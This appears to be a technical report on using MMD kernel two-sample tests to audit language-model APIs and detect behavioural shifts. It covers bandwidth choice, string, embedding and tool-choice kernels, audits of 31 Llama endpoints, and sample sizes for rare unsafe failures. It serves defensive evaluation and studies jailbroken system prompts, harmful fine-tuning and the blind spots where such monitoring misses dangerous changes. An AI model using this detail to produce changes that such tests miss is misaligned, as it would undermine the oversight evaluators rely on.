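Song and Chen (2020) give an example of a difference that MMD mostly misses under the median heuristic in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*. They drew 50 points from each of two 50-dimensional normal distributions and ran the test at the 5% level with a Gaussian kernel, repeating each setting 1,000 times.

| Change in the second distribution | Power |
|---|---|
| Mean raised by 0.21 in every coordinate | 0.912 |
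| Mean raised by 0.21, variances 4% larger | 0.886 |
| Variances 10% larger, same mean | 0.071 |

The test barely detects a 10% increase in every variance, with power close to the false positive rate. Adding a small change in variance to the shift in the mean slightly lowers the power, even though the two distributions are then further apart.

The reason is a cancellation in the formula MMD² = (A − C) + (B − C), where A is the average similarity within the first sample, B is the average within the second, and C is the average across the two. A shift in the mean lowers C relative to both A and B, so both brackets become positive. When the second distribution instead has a larger variance, its points are, on average, closer to the first distribution's points than to each other, so B − C is negative and cancels part of the positive A − C.

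The brackets nearly cancel, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the variance in each of 50 dimensions is 1 in the first distribution and 1.1 in the second. The average squared distance is then 100 within the first, 105 between the two and 110 within the second. If every pair were exactly at its average distance, and the squared bandwidth were 105, the similarities would be 0.6211, 0.6065 and 0.5923. The first bracket would then be 0.0146 and the second −0.0143, which leaves an MMD² of 0.0003, far smaller in size than either bracket.

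Song and Chen therefore propose a statistic that compares A and B separately with their expected values under shuffling, so that deviations in opposite directions add up. It had much higher power than MMD against changes in variance and about the same power against shifts in the mean. An evaluator would want to know if a model's replies became more erratic while staying the same on average, and MMD can miss this kind of change.

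### Hundreds of dimensions

Text embeddings often have 384, 768 or 1,024 dimensions, many more than the 50 in Song and Chen's simulation. The error in estimating MMD has a bound that doesn't depend on the dimension, but the true MMD can shrink as the dimension grows, and the same error can then be much larger than the MMD itself. Reddi and colleagues trace the once-common belief that kernel tests cope well with high dimensions partly to a confusion between estimating MMD and testing whether it is zero.

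The other source of confusion was the choice of examples. Suppose two normal distributions differ only in their means. As dimensions are added, the means can differ by 1 in the first coordinate only, or by 1 in every coordinate. Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate in one experiment, and power fell only slowly. But each added coordinate then provides new evidence of the difference, so the distributions become easier to tell apart. Reddi and colleagues call a comparison fair if the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart) stays constant as the dimension rises. Shifting only the first coordinate meets this condition. Against fair alternatives, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, both for shifts in the mean and for changes in variance.

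Their formulas show how fast. With the median heuristic, the MMD² for a shift in one coordinate's mean falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the dimension. For a change in one coordinate's variance, it falls in proportion to 1/d². With bandwidths that grow more slowly than √d, the fall is exponential. The chance variation of the estimate also shrinks, but only like 1/√d if the coordinates are independent. The number of outputs needed therefore grows like √d for the mean and like d^(3/2) for the variance. Going from 10 dimensions to 768 multiplies it by about 9 in the first case and by about 670 in the second. (The median heuristic isn't always the best choice even for a shifted mean. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, Reddi and colleagues found that it makes the MMD exponentially small, and that a bandwidth proportional to d works much better.)

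When a vector has many roughly independent coordinates, the distances between pairs of points are all nearly equal. Over that narrow range, a Gaussian kernel is almost a linear function of squared distance, which can detect only a difference in means. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) prove a similar result in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*. They show that when the dimension is high, the energy distance, which is closely related to MMD but uses plain distances, detects only differences in the means and in the total variance.

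MMD can detect finer differences when it has more outputs to compare. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, show how the number needed grows with the embedding dimension d for Gaussian and similar kernels. If the total number of outputs grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects differences in the means and the total variance. If it grows more slowly than d^(3/2), MMD mainly detects differences in means and covariances. The next limit, for fourth-order moments, is d^(7/2). For 768 dimensions, these three quantities are about 28, 21,000 and 13 billion. They describe rates of growth and should not be read as sample-size cut-offs, but an evaluator with a few thousand embeddings is probably comparing little more than means and covariances, even with a characteristic kernel.

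The theory assumes that the data vary in a number of directions proportional to the dimension, but real embeddings are more concentrated than that. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, estimated that 384-dimensional embeddings of newsgroup posts lie near a curved surface of only about eight dimensions, although the surface bends enough that capturing 90% of the variance took 160 directions. The effective dimension for a kernel test is presumably between 8 and 160, so the loss of power should be milder than the nominal 384 dimensions suggest.

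### How fine a change can be

Kaleche's main result is a scale law for small features, proved for tests built from polynomials of the data. A polynomial of degree 1 can compare means, one of degree 2 can also compare covariances, and so on. If the data are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then to certify a feature of width r that holds a share f of the data, the polynomial's degree must be at least

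ln(1/f) / (2r)

For a feature that holds 5% of the data and has width 0.1, the degree must be at least 15. Halving the width doubles that to 30, while making the feature ten times rarer raises it only to 27, so the required degree is more sensitive to width than to rarity. The law doesn't give the number of outputs needed, and a degree that meets the bound doesn't guarantee detection. For example, Kaleche gives a ring-shaped distribution that matches a filled disc in its mean, its covariance and all its fourth-order moments.

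A Gaussian kernel isn't a polynomial, so the law doesn't apply to it. In practice, this helps little when the bandwidth is wide compared with the feature, because the kernel then behaves much like a low-degree polynomial, as it does in Yan and Zhang's analysis. It helps a lot when the bandwidth is narrow enough. In one experiment, Kaleche altered windows of 200 text embeddings by making them less diverse and then restoring their original mean and covariance exactly. With the bandwidth set by the median heuristic, MMD separated altered from unaltered windows with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a quarter of that bandwidth or less, it scored 1.00.

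The proof suggests, as a rule of thumb, setting the bandwidth to about the width of the change. To check this, Kaleche replaced a small share of each window with a tight cluster of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Over 26 runs, with two embedding models and two collections of text, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the cluster's radius was 1.12, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52. A few runs gave a ratio of about 4. In the runs Kaleche inspected, power peaked at two bandwidths, one near the size of the cluster and one near the median distance, and which peak was higher varied by chance.

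This is a single author's work on artificial changes, but the results agree with the Fourier formula and with model F. However, the evaluator has to know the width of the change in advance. Kaleche tried to estimate it by comparing altered windows with healthy ones, but the estimates were 1.6 to 3 times too large. Halving them gave bandwidths that worked well in the two configurations tested, though partly because two errors offset each other. An evaluator looking for an unknown failure has no altered sample to measure, and would have to try several bandwidths or choose the kernel from the data.

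## Kernels for text, tool calls and judge scores

A bandwidth makes sense only when there are distances between outputs, but a model's raw outputs are text strings or tool calls. The evaluator can apply a kernel to the strings, their embeddings, the tool names or a judge's scores. This choice largely determines what an alarm (a test result that indicates a difference) means.

| Kernel | Two outputs are similar if | A genuine alarm means that |
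|---|---|---|
| Exact match | they are identical | some complete replies are more common in one sample |
| All substrings | they have many words and phrases in common | some words or phrases are more common |
| Token match by position (Hamming) | they have the same token at many positions | some tokens are more common at certain positions |
| Edit distance | a few edits turn one into the other | one sample has more near-copies of certain replies |
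| Gaussian on embeddings | an embedding model gives them nearby vectors | topic, tone, style or meaning has changed |
| Same tool chosen | they call the same tool | the model picks some tools more or less often |
| Judge score | a judge gives them similar scores | the judge's scores have changed |

### Comparing replies to the same prompt

Gao and colleagues multiply their kernels by a within-prompt factor, which is 0 for replies to different prompts. Two outputs drawn at random both answer a given prompt with probability 1/m² if there are m equally frequent prompts, so

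MMD² = (1/m²) · Σₓ MMD²ₓ

where MMD²ₓ compares only the replies to prompt x. (Their paper gives the plain average over prompts, which is m times larger. The test is unaffected, because the shuffled estimates change by the same factor.)

For example, suppose a judge labels replies only as refusals or answers, and there are two prompts, one asking for a bread recipe and one for instructions for making a nerve agent. The reference always gives the recipe and always refuses the other request. The tested model does the reverse. Both refuse half the time, so the same-category kernel gives an MMD of zero without the factor. With it, MMD² is 2 for each prompt and 1 overall, the largest value possible with two prompts.

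When prompts differ in frequency, each prompt's weight is its frequency squared, so a prompt one-tenth as frequent as another gets one-hundredth of the weight. This is a good reason to collect the same number of replies to every prompt instead of matching the mix in real traffic.

Combining prompts makes a change easier to detect if it affects all of them. Gao and colleagues found that power rose as they increased the number of prompts from 1 to 100, with an average of ten replies per prompt. A change that affects 25 prompts equally stands out from chance variation about five times as clearly as it would with one prompt. But a change confined to one of the 25 stands out only a fifth as clearly as it would if the evaluator tested that prompt alone. Wang and colleagues use the separate terms of the sum to find which tasks contributed most to an alarm, but this doesn't help when chance variation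 in the other 24 prompts prevents the alarm.

### Kernels on strings

The exact-match kernel is characteristic on texts, but a small sample of long replies may contain no duplicates. Every kernel value in the estimate is then zero, before and after shuffling, so the test can't detect any difference.

The all-substrings kernel multiplies the number of times each possible string of tokens occurs in one reply by the number of times it occurs in the other, and adds up the products. If each word is one token, "never mix" and "always mix" score 1 because they share only "mix", while "never mix" scores 3 with itself, for "never", "mix" and "never mix". This kernel is also characteristic, but it is slow, and Gao and colleagues cut the number of simulations used to set its threshold from 1,000 to 100.

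The Hamming kernel counts matching positions, so it has one feature for every combination of a position i and a token v. For a single prompt,

MMD² = Σᵢ Σᵥ (P(xᵢ = v) − Q(xᵢ = v))²

Gao and colleagues pad short replies to a fixed length with a special token, and their kernel counts matching padding like any other match. If two ten-token replies with no words in common are padded to 50 tokens, they agree at 40 of the 50 positions. A model can therefore change the MMD considerably just by writing shorter replies, or by refusing more often, since refusals tend to be short.

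Their edit-distance kernel is exp(−d), where d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one reply into the other.

Here is the power of three of these kernels to detect altered versions of Llama 3 8B. Each test used 250 replies from each side, of up to 50 tokens each, spread over 25 prompts that ask for continuations of Wikipedia passages. The watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider later recognise its own text.

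| Kernel | Watermarked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unaltered (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Edit distance | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Exact match | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The exact-match kernel did better on coding problems, where replies repeat more often, with power of 0.77 against the 4-bit version. The weak result for edit distance probably comes from the exponential, which decays so fast that two replies ten edits apart have a kernel value of 0.00005. On long replies, this kernel is therefore almost the same as exact match. A slower decay might have worked much better.

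### The Hamming kernel's blind spot

The Hamming kernel is not characteristic. Gao and colleagues prove in an appendix that its MMD depends only on each token's frequency at each position, so any change in how tokens combine can go undetected if those frequencies stay the same.

Suppose a user asks for two words of advice about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The reference model replies "never mix" half the time and "always ventilate" half the time. The tested model replies "always mix" half the time and "never ventilate" half the time, so all of its advice is dangerous. Both models use "never" and "always" equally often as the first word, and "mix" and "ventilate" equally often as the second. Every difference in the formula above is therefore zero, and so is the MMD.

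The formula with average similarities gives the same result. Two reference replies match at both positions if they are identical and at neither if they differ, so they average one match. The same is true of two replies from the tested model. A reference reply and one from the tested model always match at exactly one position, so MMD² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, and collecting more replies wouldn't help detect the difference.

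Other kernels detect the difference easily. With exact match, MMD² is 1, because four replies each differ in probability by one half. With all substrings it is also 1, because the single words cancel, leaving only the two-word phrases. Edit distance gives 0.40. The harm-indicator kernel gives 1 if the judge knows enough chemistry to label the replies correctly.

Squaring the Hamming kernel also works here and gives an MMD² of 2. The squared kernel's features are pairs of tokens at pairs of positions, much as the quadratic kernel on vectors adds products of coordinates. It would still not detect a difference that appears only in combinations of three tokens, and the many extra features would add noise.

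An exact cancellation like this is unlikely in a real model, where changing a word usually changes the words after it. But whether advice is safe often depends on which words occur together, and the Hamming kernel does not compare word combinations directly. There is some evidence that this limitation matters in practice. Gao and colleagues found that, against half-precision (fp16) weights, the power of the Hamming test rose only slowly with more replies, while the other tests they tried could reach full power. They conclude that fp16 outputs differ from full-precision outputs in ways that are hard to capture with this kernel.

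### Auditing 31 Llama services

Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% for the Hamming test, but the power varied widely. The test detected 8-bit weights 100% of the time for Llama 3 70B but only 8% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, it detected even 4-bit weights only 12% of the time. It also detected a change of sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 almost every time, so a positive result may mean only that someone has changed a setting.

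In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Because most services return text instead of tokens, the researchers compared characters, which lowers the test's power. They treated both the full-precision and the fp16 weights as legitimate, and counted a difference only if an endpoint's replies differed from both at a false positive rate of 1%. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests found a difference. They also tested the two smaller models on coding problems and chat prompts. Each of these audits cost less than a dollar per set of prompts.

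The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Some deviations were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the MMD² between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The 20 endpoints that passed are harder to interpret. In a simulation of the full procedure, the test always flagged 4-bit weights, but it flagged an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B 0% of the time and a watermarked version 12% of the time. Passing therefore rules out some alterations but provides almost no evidence about others.

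On the coding problems, Gao and colleagues could check whether a larger MMD meant a worse model, because software can test whether a program works. Across pairs of versions, MMD² correlated moderately with the absolute difference in accuracy: a straight line accounts for 39% of the variation (R² = 0.392). Some of the mismatches came from pairs in which both versions almost always failed. For example, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code and the 4-bit version produced gibberish, so the MMD between them was large even though their accuracy was similarly low.

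The direction of the change was also inconsistent. On the coding problems, the test flagged both Fireworks' and Groq's versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The full-precision weights solved 67% of the problems, Fireworks' version solved 68%, and Groq's solved 26%. The fp16 weights, which the audit accepted as a reference, solved only 39%. Gao and colleagues recommend treating a large MMD as a reason for someone to read the outputs. That seems right, and it would apply at least as strongly to safety, where usually no automatic check is as reliable as running a program.

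### A missing space and a test based on ranks

The Hamming kernel compares text position by position, so it is very sensitive to insertions and deletions. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used it to test a service that offers Mistral 7B, and the test reported a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position. When they put the space back, the test reported a difference 21% of the time.

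A rank-based test can check whether a service runs the same model as a trusted copy without using a kernel. For each prompt, the test draws one reply from the service and 100 from the trusted copy. It scores each reply by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where a token has rank 1 if the trusted copy gives it the highest probability of coming next, rank 2 if it gives it the second highest, and so on. It then finds the position of the service's score among the 100 reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two models are identical, these positions are spread evenly over many prompts, which a standard statistical test can check. The method needs the reference model's token probabilities, so in practice it usually requires open weights.

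*DiFR* (2025) notes that the rank test and the Hamming test both check whether outputs are statistically consistent with the reference distribution. Neither test compares the two models token by token under a fixed random seed.

The rank test usually had more power than the Hamming test when Zhu and colleagues mixed replies from an altered model with replies from the genuine one. Averaged over all mixing proportions from 0 to 1, power for 4-bit versions of three models was 0.39 to 0.64 with the rank test and 0.21 to 0.63 with the Hamming test. Both tests had little power for 8-bit versions. Each test used 100 replies from the service, but the rank test spread them over 100 prompts and the Hamming test over only 10. Since the Hamming test gains power with more prompts, some of its disadvantage may come from using fewer of them.

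The rank test also reduces each reply to one number, its average log-rank, so it can't distinguish two replies with the same average, even if only one is harmful.

### Embeddings and hidden states

A kernel on embeddings is less sensitive to a missing space, and it can compare a model's inputs as well as its outputs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model* (2026) studies statistical tests on embedded queries for catching people trying to copy a model through its API. Each query may look ordinary, so the detector compares a window of traffic with benign traffic.

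Broad differences in writing are easy to detect this way. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) compared several two-sample tests, including MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic, on embeddings of abstracts written by people and by GPT-4. Most of the tests rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes.

Factual errors were much harder to detect. The same researchers looked for hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support) by computing the MMD between a model's hidden states, its internal activations, on the prompt tokens and on the response tokens. Across two models and three datasets, the probability that a hallucinated response scored higher than a faithful one was between 0.53 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing.

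In *MMD-Flagger*, Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025) compare a model's reply with other replies from the same model. They generate five replies at each of ten temperatures and compute the MMD² between each set of five and the reply they want to check. They hypothesize that this distance dips sharply at some temperature if the reply is hallucinated, and rises steadily or dips only slightly if it is faithful. A flagged reply is unstable, which is only indirect evidence that it is false.

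The choice of kernel changed these results substantially. With one set of features taken from the model's attention patterns, a linear kernel scored 0.74 on Gemma 3 4B and a Gaussian kernel scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. On Llama 3.2 3B, the same features scored 0.48 with the linear kernel and 0.62 with the Gaussian. Across all single features, kernels and models, scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.74. An evaluator who tuned the kernel on one model and used it on another could easily end up with a useless detector.

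### Tool choices

Many models act by calling tools, and the services that run them sometimes return the tool call without any text. Wang and colleagues designed their tool-choice test for this case. In one task, a request to schedule a team meeting comes with four calendar tools that have different names but identical descriptions. The tools appear in random order, and "no tool called" and "malformed call" also count as options. A model's choices in such tasks follow a stable pattern, presumably because of its training.

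Each task has only a handful of options, so 50 responses contain many exact matches. An exact-match kernel is both characteristic and practical on this small set of outcomes. The tool test, the Hamming test on text and the rank test each told apart all 630 pairs of different models.

The methods differed when only the system prompt (the instructions a provider places before the user's message) changed and the weights stayed the same. Wang and colleagues count every alarm here as a false positive, since the model is still the one the provider claims. The table gives the number of models for which each test raised a false alarm.

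| Added system prompt | Hamming on text | Rank test | MMD on embeddings | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Safety instructions | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – | 0 of 6 |
| Instructions for an agent framework | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – | 2 of 6 |

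Across the first three rows, the false positive rate is 7% for tool choice, 20% for embeddings, 53% for the rank test and 67% for the Hamming test. These percentages are rough because they come from the same five small models under three prompts. The ordering is still plausible, since a system prompt changes the wording of nearly every reply but often doesn't change which tool the model chooses.

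Wang and colleagues also tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models. Five reported more prompt tokens than the auditors had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The Hamming test flagged all five, while the tool test flagged only the one with the most extra tokens (25). Nobody outside the providers knows what those endpoints run, so these results support Wang and colleagues' explanation but don't confirm it.

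All three methods accepted 8-bit quantized versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as equal to the originals. At 4 bits, the text-based tests rejected both models, but the tool test rejected only Llama. Accepting the 4-bit Qwen is a mistake if an auditor is checking for undisclosed cost-cutting, but not if the auditor only wants to know which model family is running.

Wang and colleagues caution that an alarm shows only a statistically significant difference in tool choice. That difference may come from the way a provider serves the model, so it does not prove substitution or misconduct. The method also needs a trusted source for the claimed model.

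### Judge scores

An evaluator can instead have a judge score each reply and apply a kernel to the scores. Richter and colleagues' test for behavioural shifts, for example, compares toxicity scores. As with models C and D, a linear kernel can miss a small group of very high scores that a Gaussian kernel detects. A judge can also give several scores per reply, such as one for harmfulness and one for honesty, and the evaluator can weight them separately.

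An alarm from a judge-score kernel is the easiest to relate to safety, since the evaluator has already said which property matters. But the judge may respond to other properties. If it rates confident replies as more harmful, a new version with a more confident style will raise an alarm even if its advice hasn't changed. The kernel also can't detect a new kind of harm that the judge wasn't asked to score.

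Kernels on text or embeddings can detect more kinds of difference, but after an alarm the evaluator still has to work out what changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this. One language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from the two models being compared and proposes a difference in plain words. A second language model then scores new replies, with their sources hidden, from 0 to 100 for how well they fit the description. If the scores for the two compared models differ significantly, the method accepts the description. An evaluator could run this after an MMD alarm and then decide whether the difference matters for safety.

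### From identity to safety

Gao et al. and Wang et al. both test whether a model is the one its provider claims. Much of their procedure carries over to safety checks, including the within-prompt factor, the shuffling within each prompt and the low cost. Their false positive rates and power figures don't carry over, because they depend on what the evaluator is looking for.

System prompts are the clearest case, because an identity test should ignore them but a safety test should detect one that tells the model to drop its restrictions. Zhu and colleagues added three such jailbreaking prompts to two models and sent the models ordinary user questions. Average power over mixing shares was 0.75 to 0.82 for the Hamming test and 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test. The sensitivity that causes false alarms in the table above is useful here. Wang and colleagues did not test their tool probes on jailbreaking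 prompts, so it is unclear whether a jailbroken model would choose differently among calendar tools.

However, the text-based tests don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a harmless set of instructions and on a set of harmful answers. The rank test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the data, and all the methods improved as training went on. An evaluator couldn't tell from a positive result alone which training the model had received.

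The prompts would also have to change. A model has little opportunity to behave dangerously when continuing Wikipedia articles, and none when choosing between two equivalent calendars. A safety version of the tool test could offer options that differ in risk, such as archiving a folder, asking the user for confirmation or deleting the folder. The kernel would still ignore the arguments of the call, so it would treat deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database as the same action unless the evaluator put them in separate categories.

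Finally, quantization, watermarks and a swapped model can affect replies to almost any prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried a partial swap, in which an endpoint claiming to serve GPT-4o sent some requests to the cheaper GPT-4o mini. With 1,000 responses from each side, their test detected the swap when 60% of requests went to GPT-4o mini, but not when 50% did. The MMD² estimate was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ with full substitution and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with half. Sampling noise alone gave 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ for the genuine model, and subtracting it leaves about 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the share therefore cut the signal to roughly 30%, close to the 25% expected because MMD² scales with the square of the share. Many safety failures affect far fewer than half of a model's outputs.

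## Rare failures and the number of samples they require

Suppose a model behaves exactly like the reference except in a small share ε of its outputs, which are unsafe failures. Let P be the reference distribution and F the distribution of the failures (no relation to model F). The tested model then draws from P with probability 1 − ε and from F with probability ε:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εF

Averages mix in the same proportions, so μ_Q = (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_F. Subtracting this from μ_P leaves μ_P − μ_Q = ε(μ_P − μ_F), and squaring the length of each side gives

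MMD²(P, Q) = ε² · MMD²(P, F)

The kernel affects only the second factor, MMD²(P, F), or M² for short, which is large if failures have very different features from ordinary outputs. With any kernel, M² is multiplied by ε², which is 0.0001 at a failure rate of 1% and 0.000001 at a rate of 0.1%.

The formula assumes that failures displace every kind of ordinary output in proportion, but Model A's harmful replies displaced only safe help. In that case, M² is the squared MMD between the failures and the outputs they replaced. It equals 2 for the same-category kernel, and 0.01² × 2 gives the earlier value of 0.0002. Failures that closely resemble what they replace are harder to detect. If a model gives a lethal dose in place of a safe one, for example, M² under a kernel on embeddings may be close to zero even before it is multiplied by ε².

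### From MMD² to a number of outputs

Two samples of n outputs from P will have slightly different average features. Each average has an error of order 1/√n, and MMD² is the squared distance between the averages, so its chance variation is of order 1/n.

When both samples come from P, the standard deviation of the estimate depends on the centred kernel, (φ(x) − μ_P)·(φ(x′) − μ_P), which is the kernel after subtracting the mean embedding from the features. Let s be the root mean square of the centred kernel over independent pairs of reference outputs. With n outputs in each sample, the standard deviation is 2√2 · s/n, or about 2.83 s/n. Gretton and colleagues derive the corresponding variance, as does *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023).

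If the estimate is roughly normal, a test at the 5% level has its threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at 4.65 s/n. When the true MMD² equals that threshold, the estimate has about even odds of landing above it, so power is about 50%. Setting ε²M² equal to 4.65 s/n and solving for n gives

n ≈ 4.65 s / (ε² M²)

For example, a Gaussian kernel on embeddings might give an average similarity of 0.6 between two reference replies, 0.9 between two failures, and 0.5 between a failure and a reference reply. Then M² = 0.6 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If s is 0.1, the test needs about 9,300 replies from each side at a failure rate of 1%, and about 930,000 at 0.1%.

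These values are illustrative and fairly optimistic, because they assume that the failures closely resemble each other, which makes them easier to detect. If the failures were as varied as ordinary replies, the three similarities might be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.575. M² would then be 0.05, and both sample sizes would be ten times larger. An evaluator can estimate s from reference outputs alone, before collecting any outputs from the tested model, but estimating M² requires some examples of the failure.

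The sample of 9,300 contains about 93 failures, and the sample of 930,000 contains about 930. As failures get rarer, the test needs more of them to detect a difference, because there are more ordinary replies for each failure, and those replies supply nearly all the chance variation.

Collecting 930,000 outputs may be affordable if they are short. In 2024, Gao and colleagues paid at most $0.14 for 250 Wikipedia continuations, and at that price 930,000 would cost about $520. Long agentic tasks would cost far more. The test also takes a lot of computation, since two samples of that size contain about 1.7 trillion pairs to compare.

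### How rough the formula is

The normal approximation works best for kernels with many features of similar weight. Yan and Zhang prove that when P = Q, the estimate becomes normal as the dimension and the sample size both grow. For a fixed kernel, Gretton and colleagues derive a different limit, a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which is skewed to the right. If a single feature dominates, the threshold rises from 1.645 to about 2.0 standard deviations.

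The same-category kernel is such a case, because the reference's outputs vary only between refusals and safe help. For model A, s is 0.48 and the formula gives about 11,000 outputs from each side, while a direct calculation gives about 18,000. The formula is therefore useful for estimating orders of magnitude and comparing failure rates, but not for setting the number of samples to within 10%.

A 50% chance of detection is also a low standard for a safety check. Raising power to 95% takes at least twice as many outputs, because the true MMD² must then be about twice the threshold.

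Extra reference outputs have a limited benefit. With m outputs from the reference and n from the tested model, the standard deviation is √2 · s · (1/n + 1/m). Compared with equal sample sizes, an unlimited reference sample would halve it, reducing the 9,300 outputs needed from the tested model to 4,650. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues kept 250 replies from the tested model and increased the reference sample from 250 to 10,000, the power of their MMD tests rose only slightly.

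### Counting failures

Now suppose that the evaluator has a perfect judge and that the reference never fails. If the tested model produces five failures, a random shuffle of the labels would put all five on the tested side with probability (1/2)⁵ = 0.031. That is below 0.05, so five failures are enough, whereas four would give 0.063. The evaluator can expect five failures in 5/ε outputs, which is 500 at a failure rate of 1% and 5,000 at 0.1%. Because the actual number of failures varies, this sample size gives a power of about 56%, close enough to the 50% above for a comparison.

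| Failure rate | General kernel: outputs from each side | Failures among them | Counting: outputs from each side | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 | 9 | 50 | 5 |
| 1% | 9,300 | 93 | 500 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 930,000 | 930 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 93 million | 9,300 | 50,000 | 5 |

When 0.1% of outputs are failures, counting them requires 186 times fewer outputs than the kernel test. The two methods require comparable numbers at a failure rate of 10%, and according to the formula, the kernel test requires fewer above about 19%. Variation among ordinary replies adds no noise to the count, just as it adds none with the harm-indicator kernel.

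A larger reference sample also helps counting much more than it helps the general kernel. With 19 reference outputs for every tested one, if both models fail equally often, a single failure has a 1 in 20 chance of coming from the tested model, which just meets the 5% level. At a failure rate of 1%, 69 outputs from the tested model give an even chance of seeing a failure. An evaluator who considers any failure disqualifying doesn't need a reference sample. At a failure rate of ε, 3/ε outputs give a 95% chance of at least one failure, which is 300 outputs at a rate of 1%.

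Most of this advantage depends on the reference being free of failures. Suppose the reference fails 1% of the time and the tested model fails 1.1% of the time. Both failure counts then vary by chance, and a 50% chance of detecting the increase requires about 56,000 outputs from each. That is far fewer than 930,000, but eleven times as many as with a reference that never fails. A judge that labels some safe replies as failures has much the same effect.

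Failures in the reference also lower the MMD. If it contains a share δ of the same failures, the derivation above gives (ε − δ)²M², so only the excess contributes. Nafshi and Makar (2023), in *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data*, study a related problem, in which one sample contains members that belong in the other. Their example compares heart attack patients with apparently healthy people, some of whom have had an undiagnosed heart attack. They show that this makes the usual estimate of MMD unreliable, but that an analyst who knows the misplaced share can calculate upper and lower bounds on the true value. For a small share, the upper bound comes from moving the members whose witness values look most out of place.

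### Why the harm-indicator kernel escapes the square

With the harm-indicator kernel, MMD² also shrinks with ε², but s shrinks too, so the test needs about as few outputs as counting does.

The permutation test sets its threshold from the pooled outputs, and if the reference never fails, a share ε/2 of the pool is harmful. For a kernel with a single feature, such as h(x), s is that feature's variance, here about ε/2. Since M² is 1, the formula becomes

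n ≈ 4.65 · (ε/2) / ε² ≈ 2.3/ε

One factor of ε cancels, so the required number of outputs scales as 1/ε. The normal approximation is poor for so few failures, and an exact calculation gives about 5.7/ε, or 570 outputs at a failure rate of 1%. This is slightly more than the 500 outputs required when counting failures, because MMD ignores the direction of a difference and the test therefore needs six failures instead of five.

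A general kernel doesn't benefit in this way, because its s reflects how much ordinary replies vary, and that stays the same however rare the failures are. To keep the required number of samples from growing as 1/ε², a kernel has to give ordinary variation almost no weight. Kernels that weight outputs by a judge's score are designed to do this.

### Failures that repeat the same text

Some failures are easy to detect without a judge. Suppose a model occasionally replies with the same leaked password, word for word, and its ordinary replies are long enough that no two are identical. Under the exact-match kernel, the only matching pairs are pairs of failures, so the kernel is equivalent to the harm-indicator kernel with h(x) = 1 for that one string. Six copies in one sample and none in the other are enough for an alarm. At a failure rate of 1%, about 570 outputs per sample give a 50% chance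 of detecting the failure, and the evaluator doesn't have to know the string in advance.

The exact-match kernel is nearly useless for detecting broad, subtle changes, as Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia tests showed, but it is very good at detecting narrow, repetitive ones. It takes almost no compute, so it would make sense to run it alongside a kernel on embeddings.

It loses its advantage if ordinary replies also repeat. Many models refuse with a stock sentence. If 30% of the reference's replies are the same refusal, the number of refusals varies by chance from sample to sample, which raises s to 0.21, and the test again needs on the order of 10,000 outputs. An evaluator can avoid this by removing known stock phrases before the comparison.

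### Failures on one prompt in 25

A failure may also occur on only one prompt. Suppose an evaluator uses 25 prompts, and the tested model fails in 10% of its replies to one of them and in none of its replies to the others. With s = 0.1 and M² = 0.5 for each prompt, testing the affected prompt alone would take 93 replies from each side.

The evaluator doesn't know which of the 25 prompts is affected, so they average the MMD² over all of them. This makes the change only a fifth as clear against the noise, so the test needs five times as many replies per prompt (465 instead of 93), or 11,625 in total.

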